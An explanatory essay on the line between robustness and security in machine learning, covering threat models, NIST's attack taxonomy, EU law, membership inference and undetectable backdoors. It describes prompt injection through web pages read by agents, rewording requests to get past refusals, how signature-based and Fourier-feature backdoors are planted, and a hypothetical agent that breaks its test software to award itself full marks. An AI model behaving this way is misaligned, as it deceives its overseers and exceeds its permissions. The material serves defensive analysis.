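Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service for which an attacker would need indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example. Subtle changes can make an attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery, but an attacker who cannot make a change invisible can usually make a visible one or start from another example. To hide a stop sign from a car, for instance, an attacker can knock it over. Yet Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that limited the attacker to small changes to a given input, usually within a ball of the kind used in R₄.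 They add that such a ball poorly represents what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change by the usual measures of distance.

The finding rests on a search, so someone may still find a system where indistinguishability is essential. Small changes can also do harm, because an attacker who may send anything may send a slightly altered image. But the finding undermines the assumption that real attackers will make only small changes.

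### Why the order of moves matters

In the formal games of Barreno and colleagues, the defender first chooses a learning procedure H. Applied to training data X, it produces a model f = H(X). The attacker has a procedure A for choosing the test data, which may depend on what they know about X and f. The defender then pays

C(x₁, f(x₁), y₁) + … + C(xₙ, f(xₙ), yₙ)

where C is the cost of giving an input the label f(x) when the right one is y. In a causative attack, the attacker also influences X. The attacker has the advantage of choosing the test data for this particular f.

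An invented example shows how much this advantage can be worth. A provider can run one of two filters. Filter A misses 5 per cent of spam disguised with spaces and 40 per cent of spam disguised with synonyms. For filter B, the figures are reversed. If the spammer has to commit to a disguise first, the provider picks the filter that suits it and misses 5 per cent. If the provider has to commit first and the spammer can find out which filter is running, the spammer picks the other disguise and 40 per cent gets through. In general, with L(f, a) as the defender's loss from model f under attack a,

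max over a of min over f of L(f, a) ≤ min over f of max over a of L(f, a)

The left side is the loss when the defender moves second, and the right side is the loss when it moves first. Secrecy can close part of the gap. If the provider picks the filter for each message by a coin toss that the spammer cannot predict, 22.5 per cent of the spam gets through with either disguise.

Gilmer and colleagues explain why moving second helps a learning system in particular. If an attack procedure does not depend on the defender's model, it produces inputs from a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the procedure does depend on the model, each new model changes the attack, so there is no fixed distribution to learn, and a defender who moves first must withstand attacks that nobody has devised yet.

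Gilmer and colleagues attribute a series of failed defences to confusion about what the attacker can do. Several research groups proposed detecting adversarial examples by their statistical properties, and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules about the attacker might have avoided this cycle, since a detector trained on a known attack may be useful against an attacker who cannot respond to it, even if it fails against one who can.

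In practice, many games repeat, and both sides can respond. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, known for his incompleteness theorems. The agency presents the proof as support for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. A defender who follows this model tries to respond quickly to attacks that occur rather than anticipate every one.

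How well a defender can do by updating its defences after each attack depends on how much harm a successful attack does. A mail provider can tolerate missing some spam on Monday if it learns to catch it by Tuesday. But a company cannot make a stolen model secret again by updating its defences, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot force people to replace their copies. In such cases the defences have to be good from the start.

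### NIST's taxonomy, from classifiers to agents

The latest final edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, combines many of these distinctions. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It groups attacks on the confidentiality of models and data under "privacy". It leaves out inaccuracy that no adversary exploits and conventional cyberattacks on the computers that run a model.

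The 2025 edition treats predictive systems, such as spam filters, separately from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. For generative systems it adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's technical restrictions on the model's use. A user might word a request so that a chatbot gives instructions its developer trained it to refuse. This breaks the owner's rules of use, but a definition of security limited to secrets, errors and outages would miss it, because the chatbot may answer accurately and promptly without revealing any secrets.

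An attacker of a generative system may also control web pages or documents that the model reads while it works, a capability Vassilev and colleagues call resource control. Because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, someone who controls a page can attempt prompt injection without using the system, and the victim is often the legitimate user. If the model is part of an agent that can use tools such as a web browser or run code, a successful attack may lead to actions as well as text. The 2025 edition devotes only a short section to agents and describes security research on them as being in its early stages.

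NIST has since paid more attention to agents. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the agency asked industry in January for advice on agent security and named hijacking, backdoors and data poisoning among the risks. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with a separate index of these attacks. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the previous edition used "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this change to an executive order on what federal agencies call the technology.

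The same article describes voluntary guidance from NIST and two other US agencies on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. The guidance covers agents that take uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' rules or safeguards. Such an incident may involve no outside attacker, but the operator still needs to know what the agent can access, which tools it can use and how many attempts it can make. A threat model normally specifies these things for an adversary.

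## Where the line between the two is drawn

When an agent undermines its operator's rules without any outside attacker, it is unclear whether the operator has a security problem or an unreliable system. The answer can affect which team deals with the failure, which legal duty applies and who pays for research on it. People draw the line between robustness and security in three main ways: by the intent behind a failure, by the severity of the change the system must withstand, or by whether the failure breaks a rule the system must enforce.

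### Three criteria

If the line is drawn by intent, accidents fall under robustness and attacks under security. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a NIST presentation (Vassilev, 2025), similarly divides AI risks into inherent ones, such as errors and hallucinations, and adversarial ones, which people cause deliberately. The inherent group also includes cybersecurity flaws in the computers that run a model. Such flaws may be honest mistakes, but they matter largely because someone could exploit them. Classifying events by intent therefore works, but classifying flaws this way works less well, because the same flaw can lead to both an accident and an attack.

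Much machine-learning research draws the line by severity, treating average change, as in R₂, and worst-case change, as in R₄, as separate problems. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers also judge results on the two problems by different standards. A single successful adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence) can discredit a defence, whereas a method that prevents most accidents is still useful.

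Severity and intent often coincide, but either can occur without the other. A spammer may attack a filter with a million copies of one crude message, and testing the filter on last week's mail will show well enough how it handles them. A railway may need to know how its obstacle detector performs in the worst storm on record, even though no attacker is involved.

Security engineers usually draw the line by reference to a security policy, which states what a system must protect and who may do what with it. The CERT Coordination Center, an organisation at Carnegie Mellon University that works on software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. The cause can be a programming defect,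 a configuration choice or a change in the environment, so a vulnerability can exist without anyone intending harm.

In conventional software, labelling a flaw a vulnerability has practical consequences. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each listed flaw an identifier. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in a national database that accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. The catalogue's rules leave a lot to judgement. If a product's owner considers a flaw a vulnerability, it counts as one, even if other companies that use the same code disagree.

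### The detector that misses winter hats

*Comments on NIST IR 8269* (2020), by three researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), applies the policy criterion to a single model in two places. It responds to NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy of attacks. All three researchers also co-wrote the paper by Spring and colleagues, so the two sources do not support the criterion independently.

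Their model counts the people in each frame of a video and can save a small picture whenever it counts someone. At a secure door, it helps enforce a rule that everyone must present a badge and type a PIN to enter. In a chain of pharmacies, it counts the customers waiting in line so that the company can predict how many staff it needs. The pharmacy's security policy restricts access to the count and protects the customers' identities, but does not require the count to be accurate.

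Suppose the model has trouble detecting people in winter hats. At the door, SEI treats this as a security risk because an intruder could put on a hat and follow an employee inside. In the pharmacies, SEI treats it as a matter of robustness because branches in warm and cold regions become hard to compare. Both verdicts hold even if someone designs a hat specifically to fool the model. The verdicts are reversed for the saved pictures, which help with audits at the door but would reveal who was in line at the pharmacies. The policy therefore requires pharmacy staff to keep that feature off.

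Classifying by intent gives different answers. If an employee in a woolly hat is deep in conversation and follows a colleague through the door without using her badge, she has broken the rule and the detector has missed her, but this is a robustness failure because she meant no harm. A prankster who wears a specially designed hat in the pharmacy has carried out an attack, even though nothing the policy protects was harmed. Classifying by severity depends on the type of hat instead. Engineers can collect footage of ordinary hats every January and measure their average effect, while the designed hat calls for a worst-case test. This helps in planning tests, but it doesn't distinguish between the door and the pharmacy.

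Policy handles this case best because it explains why the flaw needs an urgent fix at the door but can wait in the pharmacy. SEI also gives a practical reason to avoid relying on intent. Defenders set permissions, so they can tell whether someone has exceeded them, but they may never learn what the person intended. For example, the door's records can show that someone entered without a badge, but not why.

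Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability still depends on how well the owner has written the policy. Suppose the pharmacy chain closes its quietest branches, and a competitor gives customers at one branch hats designed to hide them from the count, so that the branch looks deserted. Most people would call this sabotage, but SEI's policy for the pharmacies doesn't cover it. The chain could add a rule against manipulating the count, or argue that the rule was already implicit. Accepting implicit rules fills the gap, but people could then disagree, after the harm is done, about whether a flaw was a vulnerability.

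### A failure that others copy

Users can find a failure by accident before any attacker does. Suppose an unusual phrase makes a company's chatbot reveal another customer's address, and one conversation in a million contains the phrase. With 100,000 conversations a day, the chatbot will reveal an address about once every ten days. Then a customer mentions the phrase online, and 5,000 people try it the same evening. As Qi and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls what triggers a one-in-a-million failure may be able to cause it every time.

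If the line is drawn by intent, the first leak is an accident and the later ones are attacks, even though the model has not changed. The distinction helps the company predict what comes next, because people trying to obtain addresses may look for a new phrase once the company blocks the old one. But if the company waits for signs of bad intent, it will rank the first report by how often the failure occurs and, because the failure is rare, probably leave it for later.

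Worst-case analysis avoids this mistake because it ignores how rarely the phrase occurs by chance. But it does not show whether the failure matters, and it could give the same weight to a phrase that merely makes the chatbot answer in verse. The company needs its policy to determine whether the failure matters. Under that policy, revealing an address is a violation the first time it happens, whoever typed the phrase. The company therefore needs two criteria to handle the copied failure, policy to identify it as a security matter and severity to show that its rarity offers no protection.

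Intent also comes in degrees. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area of casual users who try adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. In a milder case from 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions that included making a profit. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that Claude offered steep discounts when employees asked, failed to recognise when people were exploiting its pricing, and lost money. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

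Asking for a discount is hardly an attack, and trying to sort customers into honest hagglers and manipulators would be hopeless. A minimum-price rule would make that sorting unnecessary, because any sale below the minimum would be a violation. The owner would still have to decide whether the rule is meant to protect an asset or is only business advice.

### An agent with no attacker behind it

Suppose a developer tests an agent's programming skills on an isolated computer. The agent cannot solve the task, so it exploits a flaw in the test software, opens the file that stores its score and gives itself full marks. No outsider is involved, and the developer asked it only to solve the task.

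Intent is hard to apply here. No person meant to attack anything, and whether the agent did depends on whether a program that searches for a high score has intentions. The developer should not have to settle that question before securing the file. Calling the event an accident would also be misleading, because the agent may find another flaw after the developer fixes this one. Accidental causes, such as a storm or unusual clothing, do not adapt to a fix in this way.

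The measures R₁ to R₄ do not fit well either, because they concern changes to what a model receives, and this agent received an ordinary task. Worst-case analysis is still useful if the developer applies it to the test environment. An agent seeking a high score may try every flaw it can reach, so an environment that withstands random errors may still be exploited.

The clearest test is whether the agent violated a policy. If the developer had barred the agent from the marks file, it did, and the developer has a security incident. SEI recommends a federal definition of "incident" that includes violations of security or acceptable-use policies, whether or not they were intentional. It recommends a definition of "attack" that requires an intentional act. The developer can therefore respond to the incident without deciding whether it was an attack.

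An agent can also do serious damage without breaking any rule about access. If the developer allows it to delete old files and it deletes the wrong ones, it has used its permission badly but has not exceeded it. This is a failure of robustness or of the agent's instructions, even though it may do more harm than a few false marks.

### Intent in European law

The European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act largely separates robustness from cybersecurity by whether a disruption is deliberate. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems, such as those that evaluate creditworthiness or decide university admissions, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Article 15(5) requires them to be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

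Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that Article 15(4) deals with unintentional causes and Article 15(5) with intentional ones. They match natural robustness to Article 15(4) and adversarial robustness to Article 15(5), but only as a simplified guide. Article 15(5) extends well beyond adversarial robustness, since it is also meant to protect systems from denial-of-service attacks and the theft of model weights.

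The wording seems to set a stricter duty for accidents than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, but only "resilient" to attacks, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this may be because providers have more control over unintentional causes than over attackers. If the door system counted as high-risk, its provider might owe slightly more protection against an employee's woolly hat than against an intruder's specially designed hat. That justification is weak here, because the provider controls neither the weather nor what employees wear, and the door is meant to stop intruders.

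The agent that changes its own marks fits Article 15(5) poorly because the agent is the system itself, not an unauthorised third party. Article 15(4), which covers faults within the system, seems closer. But neither paragraph would normally apply during the test, because the Act exempts systems in development unless the provider tests them under real-world conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an agent does not necessarily count as high-risk even after release. They consider all of the Act's proxies for performance ill-suited to agents, but think robustness comes closest to capturing concerns about agents that perform tasks unreliably.

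Dividing the two by intent also conflicts with the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. Its definition of a cyber threat covers anything that might harm those systems or people, or interrupt the systems' operation, whether or not anyone intends it. An accidental failure can therefore be a cybersecurity matter under the 2019 law and a robustness matter under the 2024 one.

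Providers may have to deal with both definitions at once. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues take this to suggest that the broader definition applies to the AI Act too, despite the narrower wording of Article 15(5). A provider whose certificate covers accidental failures may then be unsure how much of the work behind it also counts towards robustness.

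The AI Act is also inconsistent about this. Recital 27, part of the Act's introductory explanation, treats resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance as part of "technical robustness", which would put deliberate subversion on the robustness side of the line. Nolte and colleagues trace the wording to ethics guidelines from 2019, in which robustness included resistance to attacks. The European Commission's first draft of the Act later moved such resistance to cybersecurity, and Nolte and colleagues think the recital's wording is left over from the guidelines. Recitals are not strictly binding, but the EU's highest court has given them considerable weight.

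Providers now have longer to prepare. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the obligations for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They cite the Council of the EU's final approval, in June 2026, of a package simplifying the rules.

Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards, technical specifications that the Commission has approved. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies to deliver them by 30 April 2025, with separate specifications for robustness and cybersecurity. Late that year, *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found that the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness. That standard gives a general overview of assessment methods for neural networks and describes robustness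 as maintaining performance under any circumstances.

That description does not separate accidents from attacks. Another part of the series, covering tests and metrics, was still in development. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for terms and principles, combined with specific standards for each field, because a hospital scanner and a shoplifting detector face different changes and can tolerate different errors.

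### Separate budgets for accidents and attacks

American research funders have drawn a similar line, in a debate that usually contrasts security with "safety". Qi and colleagues define safety as preventing a system from harming the world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They list robustness to distribution shift as a typical safety problem. Other researchers treat AI security as part of AI safety, or the reverse.

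The US National Science Foundation's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems listed robustness as a property of safe systems, but excluded research on security against adversaries. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has supported defences against such adversaries through its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Both agencies have funded "robustness", but in different senses. A researcher studying ordinary and specially designed hats together might have to split the project between them.

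Qi and colleagues argue that people who manage AI risks should consider safety and security together. One of their reasons is that an academic may assume a term such as "AI safety" includes protection against attackers, while an official who is used to separating safety from security leaves attackers out, and the omission can go unnoticed. Medical devices offer a precedent. US regulators already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 they had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers also considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed legislation on it in 2022. Translation can add to the confusion, because Chinese and Russian each have a single word that covers both safety and security.

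Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on a language model for evidence that AI developers neglect security, and found 299 matches for "safety" but only five for "security". This is weak evidence, because developers can discuss attacks without using the word. A better argument is that training language models to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm and works against people who ask plainly and accept the refusal, but determined users reword their requests until the model complies. Developers who want to prevent misuse therefore also have to protect the refusals from attack.

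Critics reply that breaking these safeguards does little harm if the model's answer is useless, as with naive instructions for building a bomb. Qi and colleagues argue that the broken safeguard is a security failure in itself, and that studying such failures now prepares developers for models whose answers would be more dangerous. The policy criterion supports their argument, because if the owner has forbidden such instructions, the user has violated the policy even if the bomb would never work. The amount of harm can still reasonably affect how quickly the owner responds.

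Safety and security can be treated together and still be scored separately. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation focused on determined attackers may reject cheap measures that would prevent many accidents, while one focused on accidents may overlook large-scale attacks. They discuss watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. A watermark can help a reader recognise AI-generated text if nobody has tried to remove it, but an attacker with enough information about the system can produce text with the same meaning and no mark. A law requiring watermarks could therefore reduce honest confusion about where a text came from, but it would be a mistake to rely on it to catch forgers.

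## Whether robustness brings security, and whether security needs robustness

People often argue that a robust model makes the system around it secure, or that a system cannot be secure if it contains a fragile model. If either argument is right, robustness and security do not need separate scores, because one guarantees the other.

### From a robust model to a secure system

The first argument runs as follows:

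1. Attackers succeed by making the model err.
2. Adversarial robustness limits the errors they can cause.
3. Therefore, adversarial robustness brings security.

The conclusion follows only if attackers have no other way to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues consider a popular example in which an attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign. The attacker could compute a subtle alteration to the sign, but this takes effort and expertise and may not work on the model in the car. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and works even against a model that withstands every subtle alteration.

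Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs even without attackers, because wind blows signs over and some junctions lack the signs they should have. A car that handles a missing sign safely is also partly protected against alterations that hide one. It may be less protected against alterations that make the model classify one sign as another. In one demonstration, a few stickers that looked like smudges made a model classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

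*Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, points out that someone who hacked into a car's software could swap the labels "stop" and "45 mph", so that the car would do the wrong thing even though the model recognised every sign correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found less dramatic cases of the same problem. The vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

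The second premise is true only of the changes that the robustness claim covers. Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known defence for classifiers of handwritten digits, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its stated limits. They changed the background of each image without any limit, leaving the digit easy to read, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

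An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary data. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, without certainty about what attackers can do, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security".

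In the same paper, however, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that the number of inputs a model gets wrong usually matters less than whether an attacker can easily find the errors, repeat them and use them against other models. Images made with the fast gradient sign method are a vanishingly small share of all possible images, but most undefended models misclassify them, and anyone can generate more. A worst-case test can therefore find a weakness that barely affects the average error rate.

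Worst-case tests also set a lower bound on the error. If an attack fools a model on 30 of 100 test images, the worst-case error on those images is at least 30 per cent for the changes the attack used. This is a lower bound on the risk to the whole system only if real attackers can make those changes and profit from the errors. Passing a test sets no upper bound on the error, because a better attack might still fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that turned out to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

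Robustness still closes one route into the system, which is valuable if that route is the easiest. Strong encryption has a similar benefit. Spies usually bypass it by hacking the computers that use it, but Schneier on Security explains that they have to do this one target at a time and so must choose their targets. A robust model stops attackers from using its normal inputs, which is safer for them than breaking into a computer and may be easier to repeat on a large scale.

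### Robust models that reveal their training data

Adversarial training can also weaken security by making a model leak more about its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to learn whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a successful attack can reveal that a particular person was a patient there.

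In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured this risk for six defences of image classifiers. Their simplest attack classifies an image as a member of the training set if the model's confidence in the correct label reaches a threshold. A variant perturbs the image before applying the threshold. They drew members and non-members with equal probability, so random guessing would be right half the time. Each row of the table gives the better attack's result for adversarial training on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

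| Largest change to each pixel value during training | Accuracy on new, unaltered images | Correct guesses about membership |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.01% | 57.43% |
| 2/255 of the full range | 93.74% | 66.54% |
| 4/255 | 91.19% | 72.43% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 75.67% |

Song and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50 per cent. This advantage rose from 14.86 to 51.34 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. The largest increase was a factor of four and a half, on photographs of faces. The middle column matters when an attacker submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. The ordinary model misclassifies about one image in 20, and the most robust model about one in eight.

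The leak occurs because adversarial training makes the model stable around each training image, and much of that stability does not carry over to new images. When Song and colleagues attacked the most robust model, it still classified 96 per cent of training images correctly, but only 47 per cent of new ones. An attacker can therefore test whether an image was in the training set by perturbing it and checking whether the model stays confident. Song and colleagues also removed individual images from the training set and retrained the models. The robust model's confidence in those images changed more than the ordinary model's, which shows that it depended more on each one.

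Robustness did not always increase the leak. Three defences that train on a provable bound on the worst case leaked less than ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. But those models fitted their training data poorly, reaching 75 to 90 per cent accuracy on it, compared with 100 per cent for the ordinary model. Song and colleagues then used one of the three defences to train a model on a fifth of the CIFAR10 training images, few enough for it to fit well. Up to 78.5 per cent of guesses were correct for that model, compared with 71.5 per cent for the ordinary one. The leak therefore seems to depend on how closely a robust model fits its training data.

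The absolute figures need caution because Song and colleagues assumed equal numbers of members and non-members and chose the threshold that worked best. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, criticise tests of a newer attack for assuming that half the candidates are members and for setting thresholds with data an attacker would not usually have. If only one record in ten were a member, and the attack were equally accurate on members and non-members, 57 per cent accuracy would mean that only 13 per cent of flagged records were members. With the robust model's 76 per cent, the share would be 26 per cent. The attacker would usually be wrong about a flagged record in either case, but would be right about twice as often against the robust model.

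Song and colleagues may also have underestimated the risk. Most of their attacks used one threshold for all images, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that adjusting the threshold for each example greatly improves such attacks. The leak is a security failure only if the owner's policy protects the training data, as a hospital's would if it had promised confidentiality.

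### Backdoors that pass every efficient test

A buyer may be unable to tell whether a model is robust. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model that decides on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But a dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then charge customers to learn how to change a few digits in their application so that the model approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the bank cannot detect such a backdoor.

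One of their constructions works for any classifier. It adds a routine that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's answer, and only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. Someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check, but still could not find an input that triggers it.

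The other main construction remains hidden from a bank that has every weight and all the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( w₁ · cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ · cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) )

The trainer draws the vectors g₁ to gₘ at random, then fits only the output weights w. A dishonest trainer draws vectors that look random but have a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. If an input has 10,000 numbers, altering about ten of them could be enough to flip the answer, ignoring constant factors in the theorem.

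To detect the pattern, the bank would have to tell the trainer's vectors from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that this is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The theorem therefore assumes that the problems are hard in the worst case and that the bank's test runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The dishonest company needs to control only the random numbers and can otherwise follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data.

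A model with such a backdoor is not robust, since a small change to any input can flip its answer. But suppose the bank asks for a training method that is guaranteed to produce a robust model. If the company training the model can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the bank may receive a model that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one. A certificate that relies on examining the finished model then does not protect the bank from the company.

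The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. The proofs for the case where the bank can inspect the weights cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. Developers usually train all the layers of a network after initialising it at random, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive this training. They call the result a proof of concept. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the construction into software and examines whether an attacker would need special cryptographic tools or only ordinary numerical libraries. Like the theorem, the implementation relies on the unproven hardness assumption.

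The bank can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company used them correctly. This requires much more computation than ordinary training, and it helps less if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the procedure. Retraining the model a little may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that further gradient steps leave it unchanged. The bank could also average the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with different random noise added. This stops a backdoor from being triggered by changes much smaller than the noise, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor for larger changes, and more noise makes the model less accurate for honest applicants.

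### From a fragile model to an insecure system

The argument in the other direction has three premises:

1. Some input will fool a fragile model.
2. An attacker who keeps looking will find such an input and submit it.
3. Once the model errs, the attacker can break the system's rules.
4. Therefore, no system that contains a fragile model is secure.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial data set on which an adversary could reliably find errors even in models that were wrong less than once in 100 million ordinary cases. But if nearly every model is this fragile, the argument rules out nearly every system that uses one. It might also rule out systems that rely on people, since disguises and camouflage fool human guards. Security engineers routinely build reasonably secure systems from insecure parts by trying to make the other two premises false.

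Authenticating inputs makes it harder for attackers to submit the adversarial inputs they have found. The bank could take income figures from records that employers have digitally signed, so that applicants cannot edit them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recommends signing each training example together with its label, so that changing either later invalidates the signature. An attacker would then have to alter examples before anyone labels them, or work as a labeller.

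Authentication inconveniences honest users and requires administrative work, since someone has to issue, protect and replace the keys. Raff and colleagues discuss a Chinese tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals animated stolen photographs with deepfakes, passed the check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest making people register in person and then sign with a cryptographic key. This would have made the fraud much harder, but honest users would also have had to register in person. A signature also shows only who vouched for the data, so it does not stop a genuine employer from lying about a salary.

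Limiting a model's permissions reduces what an attacker gains from its errors. The bank might let the model approve loans of up to £1,000 and refer larger ones to staff. The bank could then lose at most £1,000 each time the model is fooled, but honest customers who need more would have to wait. Designs that isolate a fragile language model follow the same principle. The bank can also restrict what the model reveals. If applicants see only "approved" or "refused", attackers learn less from each attempt, but honest applicants who are refused don't find out how close they came to approval.

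Human checks catch some errors before they do harm. Gilmer and colleagues consider a driver who alters a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. If a misread plate leads to a human review, the alteration achieves nothing. But reviewing everything is expensive. If a bank receives 10,000 applications a day and each takes five minutes to check, it needs more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing a random sample is cheaper, and Raff and colleagues point out that it can put an upper limit on estimates of how common attacks are. If 300 randomly chosen applications contain no attack, the bank can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are attacks, provided its reviewers would recognise one.

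These measures are hard to apply in some systems. Antivirus software for home users runs on the user's own computer, so attackers can get a copy, take it apart and test malware against it in private. Researchers did this with a product from Cylance. They found strings that the product associated with harmless programs and added them to malicious files, which the model then classified as safe. The good-word attack on spam filters works the same way. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies here. The argument from fragility is therefore strongest when attackers have their own copy of the model and its output takes effect at once.

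### How repeated attempts change the odds

The second premise concerns an attacker who keeps looking, so the number of attempts is crucial. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives these chances of at least one success:

- 1 attempt: 1 per cent
- 5 attempts: 4.9 per cent
- 100 attempts: 63 per cent
- 500 attempts: 99.3 per cent

Halving the attacker's success rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent per attempt would still leave a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, so limiting the attacker to five attempts protects the system far better. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every component and all the model's weights. They therefore recommend that a system stop processing inputs and revealing answers after several wrong ones.

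A lockout works only if the attacker cannot easily start again. Suppose the bank blocks an identity after five refused applications. With 100 false identities, the attacker is back to 500 attempts. On average, they need about 20 identities to get one loan. If each false identity costs £100, they spend about £2,000 to obtain £1,000. The model is just as fragile as before, but this attack now loses money. The lockout also blocks some honest customers who make several mistakes.

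The formula can be badly wrong when attempts are not independent. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, sending one failed application 500 times is no better than sending it once. Attempts can also be dependent when the success rate is an average across different models. Suppose a particular trick always fools the models at 1 per cent of banks and never fools the others. The trick succeeds against 1 per cent of banks on the first attempt, and still only 1 per cent after 500 attempts.

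Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can learn from failed attempts. If exactly one of 100 disguises works and the attacker tries each once, success is certain by the hundredth attempt, compared with a 63 per cent chance over 100 independent attempts that each have a 1 per cent chance of working. An attacker who can see the model's confidence may need far fewer attempts, because each score shows whether the last change helped. After the first success, others can copy the input that worked.

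Adding a second model also helps less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of attacks independently, only one attack in 10,000 passes both. But an adversarial example designed for one model often fools another, and if the second filter misses everything the first misses, it adds no protection. Evtimov and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of input, such as images and depth measurements, because an attacker then has to fool both. They also noticed that physical adversarial objects fooled video systems in some frames and not in others. A defender can treat this inconsistency as a sign of attack.

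### What attackers of deployed systems do

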